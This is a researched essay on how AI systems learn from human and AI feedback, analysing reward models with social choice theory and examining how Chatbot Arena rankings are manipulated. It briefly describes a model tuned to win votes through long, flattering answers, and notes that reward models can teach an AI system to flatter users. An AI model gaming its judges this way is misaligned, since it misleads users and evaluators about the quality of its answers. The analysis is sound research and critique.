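Ordinary contractors became less able to judge AI systems' work as the systems improved. Someone without legal training can't reliably say which of two contracts is better drafted. Companies such as Surge AI and Mercor now recruit lawyers, doctors and programmers to write tasks and assess answers.

Developers also use AI models as raters. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model compared pairs of answers using written principles. The company trained its reward model on about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Early studies suggest that AI labels work about as well as human ones on standard tests, according to Coyne, and they cost much less. Developers still set the goal by choosing the principles, but how a word such as "harmful" applies in each case depends on the AI model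 and the text it was trained on.

A *rubric* is a checklist that an expert writes for a particular question, with items such as whether an answer warns that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy. An AI model checks each item, applying the expert's one-time judgment thousands of times. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on automatic checks of mathematics and code when it trained its R1 model in 2025. Developers also use ratings from ordinary users.

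Coyne still describes human feedback as the dominant technique, but published cases differ widely in how much they rely on it. Meta collected over a million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. A year later, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI had GPT-4o, not people, rate the answers it used to train its open model Tülu 3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe their methods in general terms and do not normally publish how many human labels they use or who gave them, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the training signal behind their chatbots comes from people. Even a count of labels might mislead, because a thousand careful human labels used to correct an AI grader could matter more than the million labels the grader then produces.

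### Advantages over prices and votes

A rater's label applies to one answer to one question. InstructGPT's contractors also recorded whether each answer in the tests invented facts, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. By contrast, a baker who loses a sale has to guess whether the loaf was too expensive or too dense, and a defeated politician may never learn which policy lost her the election. Some raters can also explain their choices, and 44% of the judgments in Zhang and colleagues' dataset come with written reasons.

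Labels also arrive quickly, and a developer can choose who gives them. The developer can fill quotas by age, sex or region, or give more weight to people whom a subject particularly affects, as Ouyang and colleagues suggested for text about minority groups. A shop cannot make its customers representative of the population, and an election leaves out people who don't vote.

Representative pools of raters need not be expensive. Kirk and colleagues gathered all their ratings in one month in late 2023. They paid 1,500 people £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 in total, excluding fees and the researchers' time. Developers need specialists to judge a contract or a proof, but for questions of value, cost is a weak excuse for using a narrow pool.

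## What a reward model does when raters disagree

A representative pool of raters will probably disagree more than one hired for agreeing with the company, but the usual training method turns their labels into one score per answer. Developers who use the Bradley-Terry formula normally treat conflicting labels as noisy measurements of a single true quality. When raters want different things, however, fitting the scores also determines whose preferences win, much as the rules of an election do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that studies this step with *social choice theory*, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one result. Every reward model has an *aggregation rule*, the procedure that combines the preferences, but developers seldom state which one they use.

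### The Borda rule inside the Bradley-Terry formula

Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proposed that voters rank all the candidates and that a candidate get one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. The equivalent for an AI answer is its average win rate, the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. With unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each answer any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks the answers exactly by average win rate.

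The proof is short. Training adjusts the score r(y) of an answer y until no small change improves the fit. The slope of the loss at that point depends on the difference between how often the reward model predicts that y will win and how often y does win. At the best fit the slope is zero, so the two are equal:

average win rate of y = average over z of s(r(y) − r(z))

Here s is the logistic function and z ranges over the answers in the comparison set, including y itself; comparing y with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is the same function of r(y) for every answer, and it increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Ernst Zermelo found this matching condition in 1929 while working out how to rank players in a tournament.

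Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others. It leaves out each answer's tie with itself, which doesn't change the order here, and sets C's score at zero.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
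| B | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | – | 0.20 | 0 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but B gets the highest score because every rater prefers it to C. The reward model predicts that only 42% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% do. If the developer removes C, A scores about 0.41 higher than B, though no rater has changed her mind about A or B.

Later training can greatly amplify a small gap in scores. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it penalized the system for drifting from its starting version. Under that penalty, the ideal tuned system gives each answer with a probability proportional to P_start × e^(r/β), where P_start is the starting system's probability of giving that answer, r is the answer's score, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the starting system was equally likely to give A or B, the tuned system gives B about 21 times as often as A.

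B's victory isn't obviously a mistake. Nobody ranks B last, while 40 raters rank A last. Those 40 also place C between B and A, which may mean they see a wide gap between the two, while the other 60 place nothing between A and B. But this inference holds only if C is a sensible measure of that gap, and C is just whichever third answer the developer happened to sample. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, and that its critics think this rewards blandness.

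### Near-duplicates and majority labels

A language model that answers the same question many times tends to produce a few answers in many wordings, and the number of copies of each answer can affect the scores. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 50% prefer A to D, and 65% prefer B to D. A's average win rate is 55% and B's is 52.5%. The developer now adds a slightly reworded copy of D, which raters treat just like the original. A's average falls to 53.3% and B's rises to 56.7%. B overtakes A because it does well against D, which now appears twice.

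Halpern and colleagues describe a proposal by Procaccia and colleagues to give less weight to answers that resemble many others. In this example, each version of D would count half as much, and A would lead again. Procaccia and colleagues proved that under this weighting, adding a near-copy barely changes the scores, provided that raters' preferences change little between similar answers. But a developer must first decide which answers count as similar, and similar wording is not enough, since two replies about a medicine can be identical except for one digit in the dose.

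Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. A reward model trained on these labels follows the *Copeland rule* instead, which ranks answers by how many rivals each one beats and treats a majority of 51 to 49 the same as a unanimous one. In the example with 60 and 40 raters, this rule would put A first.

### How rater errors reveal intensity

Margins matter because they can contain some information about how much people care. In the town of 100, the labels favoured project X even though Y would have produced more total welfare, but that calculation assumed that raters made no errors. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that error-free choices cannot distinguish someone with a strong preference from someone breaking a tie.

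Now suppose that residents make more mistakes when they care less. Each resident chooses X with probability s(d), where d is how much more they value X than Y. In the last column, every difference in value is half as large, so every rater's choices are noisier.

| Group | Chance of choosing X | With differences halved |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who prefer X by 1 unit | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 10 who prefer X by 2 units | 88.1% | 73.1% |
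| 30 who prefer Y by 4 units | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| All labels | 53.2% | 48.2% |

In the first case X gets 53.2% of the labels, less than the 70% it gets when nobody makes mistakes, but it still wrongly wins. In the second case Y wins, which is the right result because Y gives more total welfare. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so when differences in value are small, each extra unit adds about the same amount to the chance of choosing an option. The curve flattens far from zero, so someone who already chooses Y 98% of the time can hardly choose it more often, however much more she wants it. Even if the thirty preferred Y by 400 units, X would still get 52.7%.

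Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, found a more general form of this problem. They assumed that the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, and showed that standard training then weights each rater's values by the variance of her choices. This variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she picks a given answer from a pair, averaged over the pairs. It is 0.25 when she is equally likely to pick either answer and about 0.02 when she picks one of them 98% of the time. Training therefore gives the least weight to raters who have the strongest preferences or know the most.

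Noisy labels have drawbacks. The noisier they are, the more of them a developer needs, and it would take about 3,200 to be reasonably sure that 48.2% is below half. More importantly, the errors help only if they depend on how much people care. A contractor who is tired or doesn't understand the question also makes errors, and those errors don't reflect the strength of her preferences. If the thirty were the tired ones, their labels would drift toward an even split and X would gain. Careful supervision has a drawback too, since in the second version of the town, making everybody more consistent could turn a win for Y into a win for X.

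### Arrow's theorem

Borda and Copeland each have an awkward feature, and in 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of this kind must have one. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of at least three options and produce a ranking for the group. He asked for five things:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
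- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Whether the group puts A above B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides.

No rule satisfies all five conditions. An ideal Bradley-Terry reward model violates the fourth, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which is why removing C changed the order of A and B. It can't violate the second, because its scores are numbers, which always form a consistent ranking.

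Elections are less constrained, because majority rule meets all the conditions when there are only two options. It also meets them when opinions line up from left to right, as in the simplified contest where both candidates moved toward the middle voter, since people then don't hold every possible ranking. Real elections with three or more candidates usually violate independence, as when a new candidate splits one side's vote and the other side wins.

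For prices, the second condition is the doubtful one. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), Buchanan objected that a market doesn't need a ranking for society as a whole, because each buyer chooses for herself. He thought that demanding consistent preferences of a society treats it as if it were a person. His objection is convincing for bread, which each buyer can choose separately, but much less so for a bridge, which everyone has to share. Since a chatbot can answer each user separately, a developer creates Arrow's problem by choosing to give each answer a single score for all users.

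Arrow's conditions also exclude information about how strongly people hold their preferences compared with one another. Quadratic voting tries to provide some of this information through tokens, and noisy labels provide a little by accident. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that public input to AI systems is hopeless. Which condition is worth giving up depends on the decision being made.

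### Cycles among raters

Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. The Marquis de Condorcet described such *majority cycles* in the 1780s.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same proportions to show that no scores can fit a cycle. A two-thirds majority implies a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps should add up to about 2.08. But the gaps between any three scores, taken round a circle, add up to zero:

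(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the raters had no preference, when they actually split two to one on every pair.

A reward model that can't distinguish two answers can't detect a preference cycle that includes both. Dong and colleagues proved that as a model distinguishes answers more finely, it loses less information about them, but there are more comparisons that no score can fit. In their tests on real preference data, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

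It is less clear how common cycles are among real raters. The chance of a cycle depends on what one assumes about their preferences. If people rank three options completely at random, the chance settles at about 9% as the number of voters grows, and it approaches certainty only if the number of options grows too. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Liu and others that the chance rapidly approaches certainty as the number of raters grows, which therefore can't hold under every assumption about preferences. AI systems can produce any number of answers to a question, so there is probably a cycle somewhere among them, but it may involve answers that are nearly tied or that nobody would want anyway. Buchanan saw some good in cycles, because shifting majorities prevent any one majority from imposing its choice permanently.

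*Nash learning from human feedback* handles cycles by not using scores. The developer trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. In the cycle above, the system would give each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats all the others, the system always gives that one, so in the earlier example it would give A whether or not C was included. It would always give A even if A won by only 51 to 49, so the minority would never see the answer they preferred.

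### How much welfare the rules can lose

*Distortion* measures how badly an aggregation rule can serve people on average:

distortion = best achievable average welfare / average welfare delivered, in the worst case

A rule's distortion is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare the rule delivers, in the worst case across every population it might face. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the welfare they might have had. When choices are error-free, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even with a limit on how strong anyone's preferences can be.

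Gölz and colleagues showed that errors make the problem milder. They put each person's value for an answer between 0 and 1, and assumed that she chooses A over B with probability s(k(u(A) − u(B))), where u is her value and k measures how reliably she picks the answer she values more. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

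This is about 1.1 when k is 1, 2.1 when k is 4 and 5 when k is 10, and it doesn't depend on the number of answers. Nash learning achieves it, so no method is better by this standard.

The town example is consistent with the formula. Suppose each resident gets no value from the project they like less. Y then delivers 120 units of welfare and X delivers 80, so choosing X gives a ratio of 1.5. After rescaling so that the largest value is 1, k is 4 in the first version of the town and 2 in the noisier one. The formula limits the ratio to 2.07 in the first version, where X does win. In the noisier one the limit is 1.31, so Nash learning has to choose Y.

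RLHF did much worse in their analysis. With no limit on how far training may move the system, RLHF's distortion is at least about k and at most some multiple of k². With the usual limit, it can grow exponentially with k. It has no upper bound if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) partly rehabilitates RLHF. (Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers.) It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the system would give before tuning. Let B be the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which any answer's probability differs between the two. If that factor is 100, B is about 4.6. When the developer caps the reward scores, distortion in a typical case grows roughly in proportion to k × B. With no mismatch, it is within a constant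 factor of the best possible.

| Assumptions | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift from the starting system | Between about k and a multiple of k² | About k/2 for large k |
| Limit on drift, any comparison data | Exponential in k, or unbounded | About k/2 for large k |
| Limit on drift, capped scores, comparisons that match the starting system | A multiple of k | About k/2 for large k |

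The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues allowed any comparison data and any starting system, while Oko and colleagues asked how the result depends on how well the data and system match. A developer can keep the mismatch small by having raters compare answers from the system it is about to tune. The risk is greater with a public dataset, because other models or researchers wrote the answers.

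Both papers describe worst cases and assume that everyone's errors follow the same formula with the same k. Neither measures how much welfare a real chatbot's users lose. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying risky training choices than for judging whether current systems serve people badly.

### Whether the theorems transfer to AI training

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and every voter can rank them all. Dai and Fleisig list several ways training an AI system differs from this. The possible answers are endless, and each rater sees only a few. Raters may not be typical of the people who will use the system. A reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen. Some classic requirements for voting rules, such as avoiding ties, mean little in this setting, and Dai and Fleisig think strategic voting is a less pressing worry when there are so many answers.

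They keep the theory but propose new versions of its conditions, which require a reward model to respect agreement even for people and answers missing from its training data. This seems the right response, because the differences sometimes make matters worse. The Borda result assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, but in practice one set of parameters produces all the scores, so improving the fit for one comparison can worsen it for another. In 2024 Ge and colleagues proved that a simple reward model of this kind can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, an error that every standard voting rule avoids. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the proof to more complex reward models.

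The choice of rule also matters more when people disagree more. If all raters prefer the correct proof to the flawed one, Borda, Copeland and Nash learning all pick it. The choice has the most effect on questions of taste, politics and morality.

### Possible remedies

The easiest change is to the loss, the formula that training minimises. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents losses that approximate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels. Both rules put an answer first if it beats every rival. If majorities should decide, that is the right result for A in the example with 60 and 40 raters. Neither rule satisfies independence. An and colleagues tested their losses only on synthetic data, so their work shows that developers could choose a voting rule deliberately, but not which rule users would prefer.

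The *sign estimator* of Aouad and colleagues uses only whether the scores put the preferred answer first, not the size of the gap. In a simulation with AI stand-ins for real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of comparisons to 8%. The proof that it recovers the right order assumes that people's values are spread symmetrically around the average. That isn't true in the town, where many people lean slightly toward X and a few care strongly about Y. The method is least reliable when a minority has the most at stake, because for a single pair it follows the majority. It would therefore choose X in the town.

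Asking raters better questions could help more than improving the formula. Suppose that half of all labels favour each of two answers. Everyone might be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer one answer and half the other. A single label from each rater can't distinguish these cases. If each rater judged the pair again some weeks later, the indifferent ones would contradict themselves about half the time and the others almost never. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person are enough, under some conditions, to work out what kinds of rater a population contains. A developer could then favour answers with broad support, or protect the people who would lose most. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly she feels.

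Data on individual raters' preferences need not cost much. InstructGPT's contractors each ranked answers to several hundred prompts, but the standard loss doesn't use information about which labels came from the same person. Developers could start by keeping and using that information.

Another approach is to protect groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) devised a method that gives different mixes of answers to users in different groups, which may overlap. It extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group at once, using only one comparison per person. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, so it lost about 7% of the best achievable welfare instead of 22%.

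The four-coffee example is much simpler than an open-ended chatbot. The developer must also name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about ten times as many labels in total as for one that makes up 10%. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the worst case is no better than before.

Personalised reward models go furthest in accommodating disagreement. A developer can't train a separate model for each user, but it can learn a few common patterns of preference and estimate each person's blend of them from a handful of ratings, so that nobody is outvoted. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of user, each of whom values only one of two answers. Whatever mix of answers a single model gives everyone, average welfare is half what it would be if each user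 got the answer they value.

Fitting a model to each person brings rater labels closer to Buchanan's market, where people get what they choose. This suits matters such as tone or answer length, but it also has two of the market's weaknesses. Halpern and colleagues note that a model fitted to one person may narrow the information that person sees and reinforce their existing beliefs. The model may also harm other people. A user who wants help writing cruel messages to a neighbour might rate such answers highly, and the neighbour has no say in the score.

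## Chatbot Arena and the manipulation of public ratings

The theory of reward models mostly assumes that raters report their preferences honestly, if not always consistently. This assumption is reasonable for contractors who never learn what effect their ratings had, but less safe for a public ranking, where anyone can vote and large companies want to come first. The best-known ranking of this kind is Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena.

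### How the ranking works

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models that the site has picked. She can ask follow-up questions before she votes for either answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway her.

The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn votes into scores, here for whole models instead of single answers. A tie counts as one win and one loss, and a clear verdict counts as two wins for the model the voter preferred. The site then converts the scores to a scale like the one used in chess, where a player 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time and a player 10 points ahead about 51%.

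The formula accounts for the strength of each opponent, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Chatbot Arena* that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But the scores are only relative, so a high score doesn't mean that people liked the model's answers. Only one of the four buttons, "both are bad", lets voters record that they disliked both answers.

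### Why developers care, and who pays

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that people were using these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. He also noted that his own favourite model rarely made the top ten.

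Voters still use the site for free. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025, and LMArena (2026) announced in January that investors had put in $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By June the company's revenue was running at $100 million a year, according to The Next Web. AI developers and other businesses provide this revenue by buying detailed analyses of how the site's users judge models. They pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly.

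Some of the firms that Arena ranks are therefore also its customers, much as companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. This gives Arena a reason to avoid offending large developers and a reason to protect the reputation that makes its analyses worth buying, but it doesn't prove that the ranking favours anyone.

### Private tests and selective publication

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Their main complaint was that a few developers could test many unreleased versions of a model at once, see how each scored, and publish only the best. They found 27 such versions from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4 and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs.

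Picking the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some chance error, and the highest of several scores probably had a lucky error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N equally good versions will on average score too high by:

| Versions tested | Average inflation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
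| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | about 2σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

The size of the problem therefore depends mainly on σ. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, which suggests a σ of about 10. Testing 27 identical versions would then add about 20 points.

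The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gave larger but inconsistent figures. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive.

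LMArena is probably right that luck adds fairly little, but real versions differ from one another, and the developer can keep the one voters like most. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of another model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. LMArena replied that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true only if the answers that win votes are also the most useful ones. Willison asked for a footnote to each top score listing how many versions the developer had tried and how they performed.

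Comparisons are also valuable to developers because each one supplies a real user's prompt and often a verdict. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public parameters together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in 34% of comparisons. No model from Reka, a small startup, ever exceeded 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often because users prefer them.

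Training on this data seems to help. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks improved little, which suggests that the model had learned what Arena users like rather than become generally more capable. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge and no human votes. The result is suggestive, but it doesn't measure a gain on the public ranking.

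Several members of the research team worked for Cohere, which competes on the site, and they began the study after a Cohere model seemed to appear too rarely. According to LMArena, its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, including Cohere, which had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. For developers that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it also promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not accept the study's main recommendation to publish the score of every version tested.

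### Llama 4 and the taste for long answers

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 and advertised that its Maverick model had come second on Chatbot Arena. The version that came second was an unreleased experimental one, tuned for conversation. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. Many of the experimental version's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The version that the public could download came 32nd when the site added it.

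The site's team already knew that presentation won votes. In August 2024 they had added it to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = s(r(A) − r(B) + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + c₄d₄)

Here s is the logistic function, r is a model's score, and the four d terms measure how much the answers differ in length and in their use of headings, lists and bold type. The fitting procedure jointly estimates the scores and the c terms, which show how much each feature sways voters. Suppose a model wins 60% of its contests with a rival, which normally implies a score gap of about 0.41. If its answers are longer, and length alone would account for that gap, the two models get the same score.

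Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the correction, two small models known for neatly formatted answers, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The site later made the corrected ranking its default.

The correction can remove too much or too little. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may be longer because it covers more, so the formula may discount some real quality. It also doesn't correct for features it doesn't measure, such as flattery or a confident tone.

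Voters preferred the experimental Maverick's answers, and their votes accurately recorded what they liked at that moment, so it needed no fake votes. This is *pleasing the judge*, which differs from *corrupting the signal*, where someone casts votes that don't reflect a preference or hides results that do. Login checks can stop some dishonest votes but can't stop a developer from pleasing honest voters. Preventing that requires better-informed judges, harder questions or more time to judge. Private reward models have the same weakness, and training on them can teach an AI system to flatter its users.

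### How few votes it takes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

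In the two deleted votes, the second-placed model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect because the fitting procedure matches each model's predicted wins to its actual wins. A model with a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent falls 0.95 wins behind expectation if it loses, but moves only 0.05 ahead if it wins.

Huang and colleagues deliberately chose the most influential votes to remove, and a result this fragile mostly shows that the top two models were almost tied, not that the whole ranking is worthless. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games also changed the leader of that ranking. A ranking based on expert judgments on 80 carefully written questions was much sturdier, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgments. The order of two nearly equal models hardly matters to users, but it matters to developers because only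 one of them can advertise first place.

People can add dishonest votes without access to the records. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated the site using about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of dishonest new ones could raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), also using a simulation, estimated that it would take roughly a thousand. Hiding the models' names gave limited protection because their answers are often recognisable.

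The second study's researchers warned the site in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast one user could vote, and software to detect malicious users. It was adding logins and tests to tell people from programs. These measures make cheating harder, though the study of vote rigging found that the defences it tried were not enough. In early 2025 the site's operators said they knew of no real attempts. That is only mildly reassuring, since a careful cheat would try to look like an ordinary voter.

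Careless voters can also distort the rankings. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and others in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved some models by up to five places.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A better voting rule can't remove every reason to vote dishonestly. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a result about every voting rule that takes everybody's ranking and always picks one winner without using chance. If at least three options could win, then either one person's favourite always wins or, in some situation, somebody can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

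Three voters are enough to show how this happens. Ann ranks three answers A > B > C, Ben ranks them B > C > A, and Cara ranks them C > A > B. The rule compares A with B by majority vote, then compares the winner with C.

| | First round | Second round | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | A beats B (Ann, Cara) | C beats A (Ben, Cara) | C, Ann's last choice |
| Ann reports B > A > C | B beats A (Ann, Ben) | B beats C (Ann, Ben) | B, Ann's second choice |

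The theorem shows that such opportunities exist, but they may be rare or hard to find. To use one, Ann has to know roughly how Ben and Cara will vote. A visitor to a public leaderboard can at least see which models have close ratings.

The theorem doesn't apply to every decision. With only two options, nobody can gain by lying under majority rule. The same is true of taking the *median*, or middle value, when people disagree only about a single quantity. Suppose three raters want answers of 100, 200 and 600 words. If the developer uses the average, 300, the third rater can claim to want 1,500 words and get exactly 600. If the developer uses the median, 200, she can't raise it by exaggerating, and claiming less than 200 would move it further from 600.

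### Raters who label strategically

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI training. In its model, each rater has her own idea of a good answer and labels in whatever way will move the final system toward it. The paper examines two training methods designed for raters who disagree and shows that a rater can gain by lying under either one. In the worst case for one of these methods, a single dishonest rater makes the system nearly worthless to the group by exaggerating her view on a feature that nobody cares about, which also shifts the system on features that people do care about.

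A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of raters. For a team of 40 raters, the size of InstructGPT's, that is 2.5%. This is a worst case, but it means that making a method strategyproof can reduce welfare far more than lying would.

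They therefore designed a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, along with the uncertainty in each estimate. It then takes the median across raters for each feature of an answer and picks the behaviour that would do best if the estimates turned out badly. The proof assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently, which may not be possible with real language models.

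Under that method, the most a rater can gain by lying falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels she gives. Four times as many labels halve the temptation. Leaving out constants, the loss of welfare is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features. More raters shrink the first term but increase the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, a developer would need four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total. The first term remains even with unlimited labels.

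In the town of 100, the median favours the worse project. If each resident reports the value of project X minus the value of Y, sixty report +1, ten report +2 and thirty report −4. The average is −0.4, which correctly favours Y. The median is +1, so the town gets X and 80 units of welfare instead of 120. But averaging works only if people are honest, since one of the sixty could change the result by claiming that X is worth 100 units more to her.

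In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied two simpler strategyproof procedures. One holds a separate two-way vote on each question the system will face. The other, *random dictatorship*, picks a participant at random and follows her preferences. People gain nothing by exaggerating under either procedure, because both ignore how strongly people say they feel. In the town, the vote would choose X, while random dictatorship would choose X 70% of the time and produce 92 units of welfare on average. Both results assume that the developer already knows what each person has reported, and neither accounts for errors in noisy labels.

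Other researchers have proposed paying raters in ways that reward honesty, or gradually giving more weight to raters who prove accurate. None of this work measured how often real raters label strategically. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists resistance to strategic manipulation as an open problem.

### What a false signal costs

Someone who wants to send a false signal through prices normally has to pay for it. A person who wants the bakery to make 100 more rye loaves a week must buy 100 more every week at $5 each, so the baker loses nothing by baking them.

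Sellers have cheaper ways to distort prices. A firm with little competition can charge more without improving its product, and rivals can agree to do the same. In 2023 an American jury found that large egg producers had conspired to limit supply and push up prices. Sellers can also deceive honest buyers, whose purchases then send a false signal about what they want. Until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars as clean when their software was cheating on emissions tests, so customers rewarded it for clean cars it had not made.

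Votes once had open prices too. *Democracy, Interest Groups, and the Price of Votes* (Anderson and Tollison, 1988) describes how British officials recorded each person's vote in a public book until the Ballot Act of 1872. Landlords could check how their tenants had voted, and tenants generally voted as they were told. Patrons who controlled enough voters sold seats in Parliament, and a safe seat cost about £1,500 in 1761. Americans also bought and sold votes openly before states adopted the secret ballot around 1890.

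Secrecy ended this trade, because buyers could no longer check what they had paid for. Anderson and Tollison did not see this as clear progress, since they thought an open market in votes might have restrained the growth of government. Some buying survived in other forms. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser found in 1981 that parties in rural New York had turned to paying their opponents' supporters to stay home, which a buyer can check without seeing a ballot.

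A secret ballot also relies on a register that gives each person one vote. Online ratings often have no such register, so a person with several accounts can easily vote several times. Secrecy does little to stop someone who casts the false votes herself. Paid contractors are easier to identify and check, but they depend on the company for their wages.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has suggested ranking models by how much paying customers use them through OpenRouter, a service that lets businesses switch easily between models. Those customers have real work to do and spend their own money, so faking their demand would be expensive. But Willison points out that a single very large customer could change the ranking by switching models.

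## GPT-4o: a model trained partly on its users' approval

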